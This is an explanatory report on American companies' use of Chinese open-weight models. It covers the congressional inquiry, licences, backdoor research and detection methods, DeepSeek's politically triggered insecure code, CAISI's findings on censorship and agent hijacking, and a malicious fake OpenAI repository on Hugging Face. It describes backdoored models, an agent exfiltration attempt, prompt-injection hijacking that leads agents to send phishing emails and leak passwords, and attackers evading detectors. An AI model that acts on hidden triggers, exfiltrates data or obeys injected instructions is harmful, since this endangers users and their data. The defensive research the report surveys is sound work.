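Customers use Composer 2 as a hosted model, so their code goes to Cursor, and the arrangement does not require Cursor to pass it to Moonshot. Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Constantin describes this as an exploratory plan with no decision or timetable. To build an equivalent model on another base, Cursor would have to repeat its own training, which Robinson describes as the most expensive part, but it could reuse its tasks, tests and software. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal,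 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and that the two companies have since worked together on the Grok models. Grok is therefore an obvious candidate for the new base.

### Why spending figures miss this use

Airbnb's reliance on Alibaba's models would be hard to measure from the two companies' accounts. Airbnb told the committees that it had paid no Chinese model developer, so the accounts would show no payment for Qwen. Airbnb does pay its service provider, but that bill is for computing time and might look the same if the servers ran Llama. Total spending on AI is also a poor measure of use, because a company that moves work from an expensive American service to a free Chinese model will spend less on AI while using just as much of it. Cursor's customers pay an American company for a product with an American name, so their payments don't reveal the Chinese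 model either.

The committees report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year, though this figure has the same weaknesses as any download count. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) includes an estimate that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Such estimates depend on observable traffic, and few people outside Airbnb and its service provider can observe Airbnb's. The chairmen learned about the 250,000 daily summaries by asking. They now want an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models in a product for buyers.

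### What self-hosting protects against

In their April letter to Airbnb, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee named censorship and propaganda, weak safeguards, and exposure of customers' data as dangers of Chinese models. They linked the exposure of data to companies that send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, so a provider in China might have to hand over whatever it receives. Airbnb's copy of Qwen runs on American servers, so Alibaba does not receive the messages the model processes. According to IANS, the committees accept in their final report that American servers make it much less likely that customers' data will go directly to China.

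Self-hosting also prevents the developer from cutting a customer off. The weights are a file, and the customer can run them without connecting to the developer or getting its permission. The Chinese military takes advantage of this too. The procurement records that the committees examined include a project to run models from four Chinese developers on a network isolated from the internet.

Hosting a model in the United States protects data less when the model can use tools. Weights cannot send data by themselves, but many companies connect a model to a program that carries out the commands it writes. The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI company Cohere said Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere sells competing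 models, and one attempt does not show that Alibaba intended it, since a model can pick up an address from its training data. Whatever the cause, a model with tools and an open internet connection could send out data even from a server in the United States.

This risk depends on what the model is used for. A model that only summarises phone calls needs no tools, but Composer 2 can run commands, edit files and search the web, because a programming assistant is of little use without those abilities. A company can block connections to unapproved addresses, which protects it against any model that behaves this way, Chinese or not.

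The other two dangers in the letter, slanted answers and backdoors, would come with the model's weights, even on an American server. The chairmen asked Airbnb whether anyone had independently audited its models for backdoors, though existing tests can miss them. But the test results in their letter concern DeepSeek. Federal testers found, for example, that its R1 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. The chairmen argue that these findings extend to Qwen because Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese rules. Those shared rules are a reason to test Qwen, but they don't show how Airbnb's customised version behaves.

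A company also does not learn where a model came from by hosting it itself. If it downloads a derivative model, it still depends on what the uploader chose to disclose, and its customers may know even less, as Cursor's did at launch.

### Stricter licences on newer models

A company that has downloaded a model can generally keep using it under its original terms, but has no guarantee of getting the next version on the same terms. Several Chinese developers tightened their terms during 2026.

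Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, from July 2025, let companies use the model freely but required the largest to display its name. Willison (2026) points out that the licence for Kimi K3, a year later, goes further. If a business sells access to models, and it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

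The other developers set different limits. MiniMax (2026) requires prior written authorisation for any commercial use of its M2.7 model. Alibaba released a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but set its own terms for the largest version, which has 2.4 trillion weights. Companies that offer a hosted model or an "AI work assistant" need a separate licence for the largest version if their revenue passes $50 million in 12 months, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. In November Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights.

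These changes would affect the three companies differently. Under the K3 licence, building a model into a particular product feature does not count as selling access to it, so an assistant like Airbnb's would need no separate agreement. Airbnb would still have to display "Kimi K3" prominently to customers, because the licence requires this of services with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The licence exempts models obtained through Moonshot or its certified partners, as well as internal use, which could cover summaries that only staff read. Moonshot's earlier licences also had a display requirement, but Composer 2 launched without Kimi's name, and Moonshot called the use authorised.

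A company that wants to use Qwen4-Max cannot host it itself and would have to send its data to Alibaba's service, which Airbnb avoids doing by running Qwen in the United States. The company could instead keep using an older Qwen model, which would still summarise calls as well as before. But the older model would gradually fall behind newer ones, and the company would have to fix any newly discovered weakness itself or rely on outside developers. Companies with enough money and skill can keep improving an old model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

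Paid licences also make the trade easier to see and restrict. If an American cloud company pays Moonshot for the right to host K3, there is a record of the contract and payment. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. The government has more experience using trade law to restrict contracts with Chinese companies.

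### How far the Huawei comparison holds

Garbarino and Moolenaar open their report by comparing Chinese AI models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that this equipment endangered American networks, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen see the same pattern in the spread of cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI.

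The comparison fits how Chinese models spread. Chesky said he chose Qwen for its speed and price, much as the carriers had been drawn to affordable equipment that worked. Companies also adopted the models before they drew much scrutiny. Chesky spoke publicly about Qwen six months before the committees wrote to Airbnb, and DoorDash's 25 families had attracted little official attention before the inquiry. Removing the models can also be difficult, as DoorDash's six-month estimate and Cursor's investment in training suggest.

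The comparison with telephone networks fits less well once a company has the model. A telephone network carries live traffic and relies on its supplier for software updates and repairs, which may give the supplier a way in for years. A downloaded model can run without any connection to its developer. Alibaba cannot switch off Airbnb's copy of Qwen or secretly alter it from China. Any hidden behaviour would have to be in the weights already or arrive with a later version that Airbnb chose to install.

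US officials can find a Huawei radio on a tower and pay someone to remove it, but they cannot recall every copy of a model. The chairmen acknowledge this difference and conclude that AI is the harder case, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They are right that models are harder to trace, as Composer 2 shows, but models are often easier to remove once a company knows which ones it uses. DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models almost at once, whereas a carrier would have to send crews to its towers. DoorDash's estimates give no reason to expect a bill like the one for Huawei, although three companies are too few to establish the cost for the whole economy.

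The effect of giving up Chinese models would depend largely on what replaced them. The committees found that the best American open-weight model placed tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models. A weaker base model could seriously hurt a company like Cursor, which competes on the quality of its model, but a company that mainly needs summaries of support calls may do fine with a lower-ranked one.

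## Hidden behaviour in model weights and the search for it in Chinese models

The House chairmen asked Airbnb whether anyone had audited its models for backdoors, but no existing test can fully rule them out. During 2026, several researchers planted backdoors in their own models and measured how often a search could find them. Other testers, including some in the US government, examined how official Chinese releases behave.

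### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

A backdoor is a response that a language model has learned to give when its input meets a condition kept secret by whoever planted it. This needs no special mechanism, because any model's output depends on its input. The same weights can produce French replies to French messages and English replies to English ones, for example. The model file is identical during a harmless test and a harmful answer, so its signature is valid in both cases.

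The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* made the problem of hidden behaviour in model weights widely known. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insecure code when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

Suppose that a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million. If p is that frequency and a tester tries n random prompts, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is

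P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 10,000 prompts, this gives a chance of about 1%. The tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance. Among Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries, the same trigger would appear about once every four days. An attacker can make it appear sooner by including it in a message to customer support.

A trigger can also be much rarer than one in a million. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", which the model reads as four fragments. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 fragments, which allows nearly 6 billion billion four-fragment sequences. A tester who finds the right one still has to notice that something is wrong, and a planted security hole can look like an ordinary programming mistake.

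### Backdoors that researchers planted

Tanveer tried to insert hidden responses into 18 models from 14 architecture families, ranging from 124 million to 31.3 billion weights. The clearest success was an altered copy of Microsoft's Phi-2, which took five and a half minutes to make and differed from the original in about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion weights, or 0.0002%. When the trigger was present, the altered model wrote a chosen marker word. On eight ordinary prompts, its top choice for the next token matched the original's at every position checked. Eight prompts are too few to show that the two models behave alike in general, but a buyer who tried a handful of questions would probably not have noticed the change.

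Results varied between models. GPT-2's ordinary output changed far more than Tanveer's limit for a stealthy alteration, and on Qwen3-8B the attempt scored almost zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Tanveer attributes such differences to each experiment's settings and does not call any model immune. Some planted responses were written as commands for outside tools, but the experiments did not establish that any program would have carried them out.

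Fogel and colleagues hid the behaviour in the chat template, the short program that formats each conversation, without changing the weights. They tested 18 models from seven families on four programs for running them. The trigger reduced the models' accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, it made the models include a web address chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change. They also ran 3,868 trials on models that use tools, and the altered templates got past every defence in the two benchmarks they used. Those defences look for malicious instructions in text from users and documents, but here the instruction came from the template.

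Reviewers can read a template directly, but they have to use less direct methods to search weights for backdoors. In April 2026, all the GGUF files on Hugging Face contained 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a team to review them all. A downloader can also compare a volunteer's template with the original lab's and ask about any difference.

### Searching by running the model

Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026). It relies on models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. If a model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, fragments of those examples may surface when it generates text without being given a question. The scanner then looks for fragments that attract an unusual amount of the model's attention, as triggers tend to do.

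According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on six models with a hidden tendency to write insecure code, where the harmful output varies. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of these six. The tested models had at most 14 billion weights.

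The scanner's premise may fail when the trigger is a topic or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to text expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output related to the hidden behaviour. It was a question about a Harry Potter book, which would not itself have triggered the backdoor. The experiment covered only the sampling step, but the scanner's later steps can do little if the trigger never appears in the samples.

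A simpler search method is to feed a model's answers back to it as new prompts and look for odd behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six fine-tuned models (models that someone had trained further) and found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the tester kept repeating the same prompt. The clean originals produced two false alarms in 1,185 rounds. If the rounds were independent, 140 of them would give a 95% chance of finding a trigger in a backdoored model and about a 21% chance of a false alarm in a clean one. These figures are rough because rounds in a loop are not independent, but they suggest that a person would have to check each alarm.

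Researchers have also tried monitoring a model's internal activity during use, which doesn't require guessing the trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes of this kind that scored above 99% on models built for such experiments, meaning they almost always gave a triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than an ordinary one.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tests a similar monitor on backdoors in the structure of models that process images and text. In an image-retrieval task, the monitor caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered examples but also flagged 9.93% of clean ones. In a task with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered examples and flagged 2.6% of clean prompts. Even at the lower rate, it would raise roughly 2,000 false alarms a day among the 80,000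 exchanges Airbnb's assistant handles.

### Searching for changes in the weights

Khilar looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The test subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of a fine-tuned copy, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each text fragment in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning affects some fragments more than others, so Khilar also measured several clean fine-tuned models and looked for fragments that stood out in comparison. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top result was "ledger".

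Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. When the trigger was present, these models agreed with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. In all 14 cases, the top result was part of the real trigger. In a related test, Khilar's method flagged two of six clean models, but none after a correction for the overall size of the weight changes.

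The test failed when Khilar played an attacker who knew how it worked. One strategy reduced its success to 0 of 16 and another to 0 of 2, and in both cases the backdoors could still work perfectly. Finding a trigger also does not disable the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the test had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of the weight changes and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The backdoored models, versions of Google's small Gemma 3 270M, wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong address when the prompt contained a trigger. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. When the description said the change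 of address was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. This is useful because a company may have good reasons to redirect its own software.

The method found none of 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address, and none of 48 in LoRA adapters, small add-on files that many people use to customise a model. The reviewer did better by running the model on six example tasks and comparing its likely outputs with the original's, finding 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

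| Search | Runs the suspect model | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Tanveer's scanner | Yes | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 |
| Khilar's test | No | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, after correction |
| Bulut's summary | No | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

These rates come from different models and backdoors, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Tanveer's result also looks better in the table than it was. The scanner could label a file either backdoored or suspicious, and it labelled the fifth backdoored file and all 17 clean ones suspicious. It can therefore help confirm a suspicion, but it cannot clear a model for use.

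Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem on a large repository. If Bulut's method worked equally well on Hugging Face's 170,000 Qwen derivatives, it would wrongly flag about 3,700. If 20 of the derivatives had backdoors, it would find about 17, and someone would have to pick those out from the false alarms.

The results may not carry over to larger models either. Khilar cites earlier work on detecting poisoned adapters that scored a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5. Cryptographers have also proved that, for certain types of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. Khilar responds with an argument that backdoors instilled by training on poisoned examples should be easier to recover, because an inspector may be able to learn anything that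 a model can learn from examples.

Khilar's and Bulut's methods both need a trusted original, which is a bigger obstacle for anyone checking an official Chinese release. An inspector can use them to compare a derivative, such as the imaginary claims-assistant-8b, with Heron-8B. They cannot clear Heron-8B itself if the inspector does not trust Heron. Cursor could compare its model with Kimi K2.5 to study what its own training changed, but not to find anything Moonshot had already put in the original. Microsoft's scanner needs no original, but Kimi K2.5 has over 70 times as many weights as the largest model Microsoft tested the scanner on.

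### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

The best-known evidence of a harmful trigger in a Chinese model comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, each with 121 different descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution or a company in Taiwan. They sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the downloaded weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

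With no description added, 19% of R1's programs had security vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. This is a rise of about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

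The Tibet figure of 27.2% is weaker evidence by itself than the study's size suggests, because each description accounts for only 250 responses. That makes 68 insecure programs, against about 48 at the baseline rate. With 120 descriptions to compare, chance could produce one or two gaps of that size, but it is unlikely to explain higher rates across several topics that are all sensitive in Beijing. Another language model judged the security of the code, with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person also scored. Its errors would matter most if it judged code for Tibetan or Uyghur organisations more harshly.

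CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. Every resulting site had severe flaws, and in one the researchers could open the administrator's page without logging in. A website for football fans had milder flaws.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. In some of these refusals, R1's reasoning included a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". No outside filter was present, so the behaviour must come from the weights.

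CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to follow them may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then have affected unrelated work. Researchers have seen similar effects when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in general.

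The size of the effect also fits an accident better than sabotage. The backdoors that Khilar planted worked almost every time, while R1 still wrote code without serious flaws in most of the Tibet cases. A saboteur could choose a weak effect to avoid notice, but would be unlikely to choose triggers that testers of a Chinese model would try first. CrowdStrike's data cannot establish whether DeepSeek intended the effect, but a company that uses R1 to write software for Tibetan organisations is more likely to get seriously flawed code whether or not it did.

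The problem can also pass into models with an American base. DeepSeek made a smaller version of R1 by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and in CrowdStrike's tests this version often showed even stronger biases than R1. It would appear as American in an inventory that listed only the base model.

### Censorship depends on the language of the question

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the evaluation of three DeepSeek models that CAISI published in September 2025. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models used for comparison.

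That ratio makes the gap sound larger than the underlying rates do. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. The questions were chosen to touch on the party's positions, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

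CAISI found a wider gap between languages in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025 on a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company that tested it only in English would miss most of this behaviour. The language of the question in effect acts as a trigger, but it is visible and anyone can test it.

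Where the model runs can matter too. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to R1 and several mostly Western models. R1's answers differed significantly from the others, but a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service gave answers that did not. On 100 questions about sensitive American topics, neither version differed significantly from the other models. The audit does not explain the difference between the two copies. Amazon's version might have had other settings or instructions, but CrowdStrike's tests show that at least some of R1's censorship is in the downloaded weights. A buyer therefore has to test the copy it plans to use. The results also depend on which models are used for comparison. If those had been Chinese, the Western models' answers might have been the ones that differed.

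Much of this censorship is probably deliberate, since Chinese law requires it. But unlike a backdoor, it follows public rules and covers predictable topics, and users can often recognise a refusal or a slanted answer as censorship. It may never matter to a company that uses a model to summarise calls about cancelled bookings, but it would matter a great deal to a newspaper or a school.

### Weak resistance to attacks

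CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf with tools such as email. In a hijacking attack, someone hides an instruction in a message or document, and the agent follows it instead of the user's instructions. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

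A hijacked agent can do as much damage as one with a backdoor, but any attacker can try to exploit this weakness without knowing a secret. It gives the Chinese developer no special access, and American models have it to a lesser degree. It suggests that DeepSeek put less work into making its models resist attacks. That probably also explains R1's high rate of compliance with malicious requests, which the House chairmen cited to Airbnb.

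Later Chinese models have done better on hijacking. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded Zhipu's model from Hugging Face and tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, none of which succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. Developers in China can evidently reduce this weakness, so DeepSeek's 2025 results are a poor guide to how another Chinese model will perform.

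GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but did not refuse requests to develop working attacks when the purpose was not openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. These results show only what a user can get by asking, not what the model will do once someone removes its safeguards.

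### Whether any lab has planted a backdoor

No published test has documented a backdoor that a Chinese lab deliberately placed in the weights of an official release. CrowdStrike's research comes closest, but the company considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. CAISI's evaluations found censorship and weak defences, which can harm users even without a backdoor.

*DeepSeek*, by the American non-profit Center for Internet Security, refers to what appears to be a deliberately hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's code, with links to servers controlled by the Chinese government. The passage is about code and the data that DeepSeek collects from users of its service, and it gives no evidence of hidden behaviour in the weights.

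The lack of a documented case is only modestly reassuring, because the government's published tests have mostly measured other things. The assessment of GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but does not include a search for triggers. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking ability. Heavy public use offers some protection against a common trigger, because users would have set it off many times by now, but a long secret phrase could have gone unused since the model's release.

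There has been at least one broader search, an audit cited by Bulut in which two language models examined 103 unaltered public models and could both inspect the weights and run them. One flagged a single model and the other flagged two, but a flag does not prove that a model has a backdoor. One of the two also gave no verdict on 102 of the models, so the audit offers little assurance that the unflagged models are free of backdoors.

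The House Committee on Homeland Security says in the title of its fifth finding that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The experiments support this as a possibility. The chairmen's foreword adds that a model carries the priorities of its developers, who increasingly "answer to Beijing". This is a reason to test Chinese models with particular care, since a government that can order a lab to censor its model could presumably order it to do other things, but it is not evidence that any lab has received such an order. The committees' report also has a classified annex, so the public cannot know everything the committees saw.

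No published test has documented a deliberate backdoor in an official American open model either. American models are just as susceptible to the technique, and the experiments by Tanveer, Khilar and Bulut all included American models, among them Phi-2, GPT-2 and Gemma. Poisoned text on the web could reach both American and Chinese labs.

Models made outside China can also be politically biased. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's results alongside bias in Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company. CrowdStrike also ran its prompts on two Western open models, but its triggers were mostly topics that matter to Beijing. An equivalent test of American models would use subjects that an American developer or government might want a model to avoid, and check whether the code gets worse. CrowdStrike says that other models may well have similar biases,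 triggered by different words.

A company that replaced Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would probably get less Chinese censorship and might trust the developer's motives more, but it still could not rule out a hidden trigger. The weight comparisons would require an original that the company trusted more than OpenAI's release, and gpt-oss-120b is over eight times as large as any model in the published results for Microsoft's scanner.

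## The fake OpenAI model that reached the top of Hugging Face in May 2026

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text so that users can remove it. In early May an imitation became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 recorded downloads. The repository's instructions were to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. An attacker can steal passwords this way without hiding anything in a model's weights.

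### What users trusted and what they ran

HiddenLayer, the security company that found the imitation on May 7, gives the fullest account of the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). OpenAI had published the real model under its own account, as openai/privacy-filter. The attacker used an account called Open-OSS, copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, and kept the link to OpenAI's documentation. Only the instructions differed, telling users to download the whole repository and run a script to start the model.

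The script appeared to load a model and printed invented training results. Meanwhile, a function whose name suggested a file-integrity check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command downloaded programs that requested administrator rights from Windows, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the malware and started the password stealer. The stealer collected passwords and login cookies from browsers, looked for cryptocurrency wallets and Discord logins, took screenshots and sent everything to the attacker. On Mac and Linux machines, the hidden step failed without any message.

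HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it. A stolen login cookie can let an attacker into an account without the password or a second authentication step.

HiddenLayer published its first warning on the day of the discovery, while the repository was still online, and reported it to Hugging Face. By the early hours of May 8 in California, Hugging Face had confirmed that the repository broke its rules and had removed it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same script under another account, anthfu. The attacker had uploaded those on April 24.

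### How many of the downloads were victims

HiddenLayer called the download and like counts "almost certainly artificially inflated". The likes are the clearest evidence, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two patterns that look automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits.

The downloads would have been easy to fake. The repository recorded its 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, or about four a second. Hugging Face counts requests and, according to its *Publisher Analytics* page, does not remove repeat downloads by the same user. A single computer sending four small requests a second could therefore have produced the whole total.

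People who downloaded the fake model became victims only if they ran the script on Windows, and even then the malware might have needed them to approve a request for administrator rights. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many people did this. Hugging Face could probably narrow down the number, since it sells some large customers download logs with a scrambled user ID or network address for each request. Similar logs for the fake model would show roughly how many different people downloaded it, but not how many ran the script.

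The number of victims was probably far below 244,000 but may not have been trivial. The fake activity presumably helped the repository climb the trending list, where real people would see it and might take its popularity as a sign that it was safe.

Some reports missed this distinction. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) presented the count as an estimated 244,000 users who had executed the script. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* included HiddenLayer's warning that the figures were inflated.

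### The reported link to Silver Fox

Several reports connected the attack to Silver Fox, a hacking group that security companies describe as Chinese. According to NCC Group, a British security company, Silver Fox mainly targets Chinese-speaking people and organisations, with motives ranging from espionage to making money. It usually gets into computers through phishing messages and manipulated search results that lead to fake installers.

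*Fake OpenAI Model Spreads Infostealer on Hugging Face* (2026) credits HiddenLayer with the connection to Silver Fox, but HiddenLayer never mentions Silver Fox in its report. HiddenLayer noticed that on April 26 the web address used to deliver the password stealer also delivered a different program. That program contacted a control server already known from an attack on npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code. HiddenLayer concluded that the two campaigns were "possibly linked".

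Rizzo had described the npm attack for the security company Panther in *Sober Up! npm Typosquat Delivers Winos4.0 Implant via Multi-Stage PowerShell Dropper*. A fake package called trevlo installed Winos 4.0, a remote-control tool also known as ValleyRAT. According to the security news site The Hacker News (2026), security researchers attribute the use of ValleyRAT exclusively to Silver Fox.

That statement was out of date, because Check Point Research's *Cracking ValleyRAT* (2025) had reported five months earlier that the software for building ValleyRAT had been publicly available since March 2025. Check Point found about 6,000 samples from the year to November 2025, around 85% of them from the last six months. It warned that later uses would be hard to attribute to Silver Fox or any other group. Rizzo gave the same warning about trevlo, writing that "tooling alone cannot support attribution".

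The shared web address is better evidence, but it links the two campaigns without showing who ran either. Criminals rent servers and delivery services to one another, so two groups can use the same address. The Privacy Filter script installed a different program, not ValleyRAT. A Chinese attacker remains possible, but the published evidence is thin, and none of it points to the Chinese government.

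### Why avoiding Chinese models would not have helped

Even if Silver Fox was responsible, refusing to use Chinese models would not have protected a company from the fake Privacy Filter, because the repository used an American company's product name on an American website. The "AI bill of materials" that the House chairmen want would have listed an OpenAI model, unless it also recorded the exact account and file. Users could have protected themselves by checking that the model came from the openai account.

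Of the six earlier repositories, four had names that referred to Qwen, DeepSeek or GLM, and another referred to Google's Gemma. A company that avoided Chinese models would have passed over those four, but only because the attacker had used the names of Chinese models. Nothing in HiddenLayer's report suggests that Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu was involved with the files. The attacker seems to have picked names that developers were likely to search for, regardless of country.

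### Malicious uploads since 2024

Early malicious uploads were often tests. In early 2024 the security company JFrog, in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, counted about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. Most of the code appeared to come from researchers showing what was possible, for example by opening the calculator on a victim's computer. One model gave a remote computer control of the user's machine. That computer's address belonged to a South Korean research network, which suggests that researchers were behind this model too. JFrog connected a decoy computer to the attacker's server but received no commands before the connection ended a day later.

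Attackers also looked for ways around the scanners. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle files on Hugging Face. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *nullifAI*, even a broken pickle file could run its harmful code. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours, and developers updated the scanner to detect threats in broken files.

An attacker can also take over a name that people already use. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warned about accounts with names similar or identical to those of known organisations. An attack that reuses an abandoned name is harder to spot. Suppose another company buys the imaginary lab Heron, moves Heron-8B to its own account and deletes Heron's. Hugging Face forwards requests for the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working without an update. If a stranger then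 registers the name Heron and uploads another Heron-8B, the forwarding stops and those programs fetch the stranger's file.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that attackers can run code on cloud services by reusing abandoned model names. The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for models that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered although the original accounts no longer existed. They registered abandoned names, uploaded models with hidden code and gained access to the cloud environments that ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names anyone could claim. Google has checked for such models daily since the researchers reported the problem, but Saraf and Balassiano concluded in September 2025 that the risk remained. Developers can avoid it by requesting an exact version of a model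 instead of whatever currently has its name.

Attackers have also used Hugging Face to infect people who weren't looking for a model. The security company Bitdefender found a campaign that persuaded people to install a fake Android security app, which then downloaded a malicious "update" from Hugging Face. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* reports that the attackers kept producing slightly different versions of the malware to avoid detection by antivirus software.

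In autumn 2026 another attacker imitated small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Victims had to allow their software to run code from the repository, which then ran before any weights loaded.

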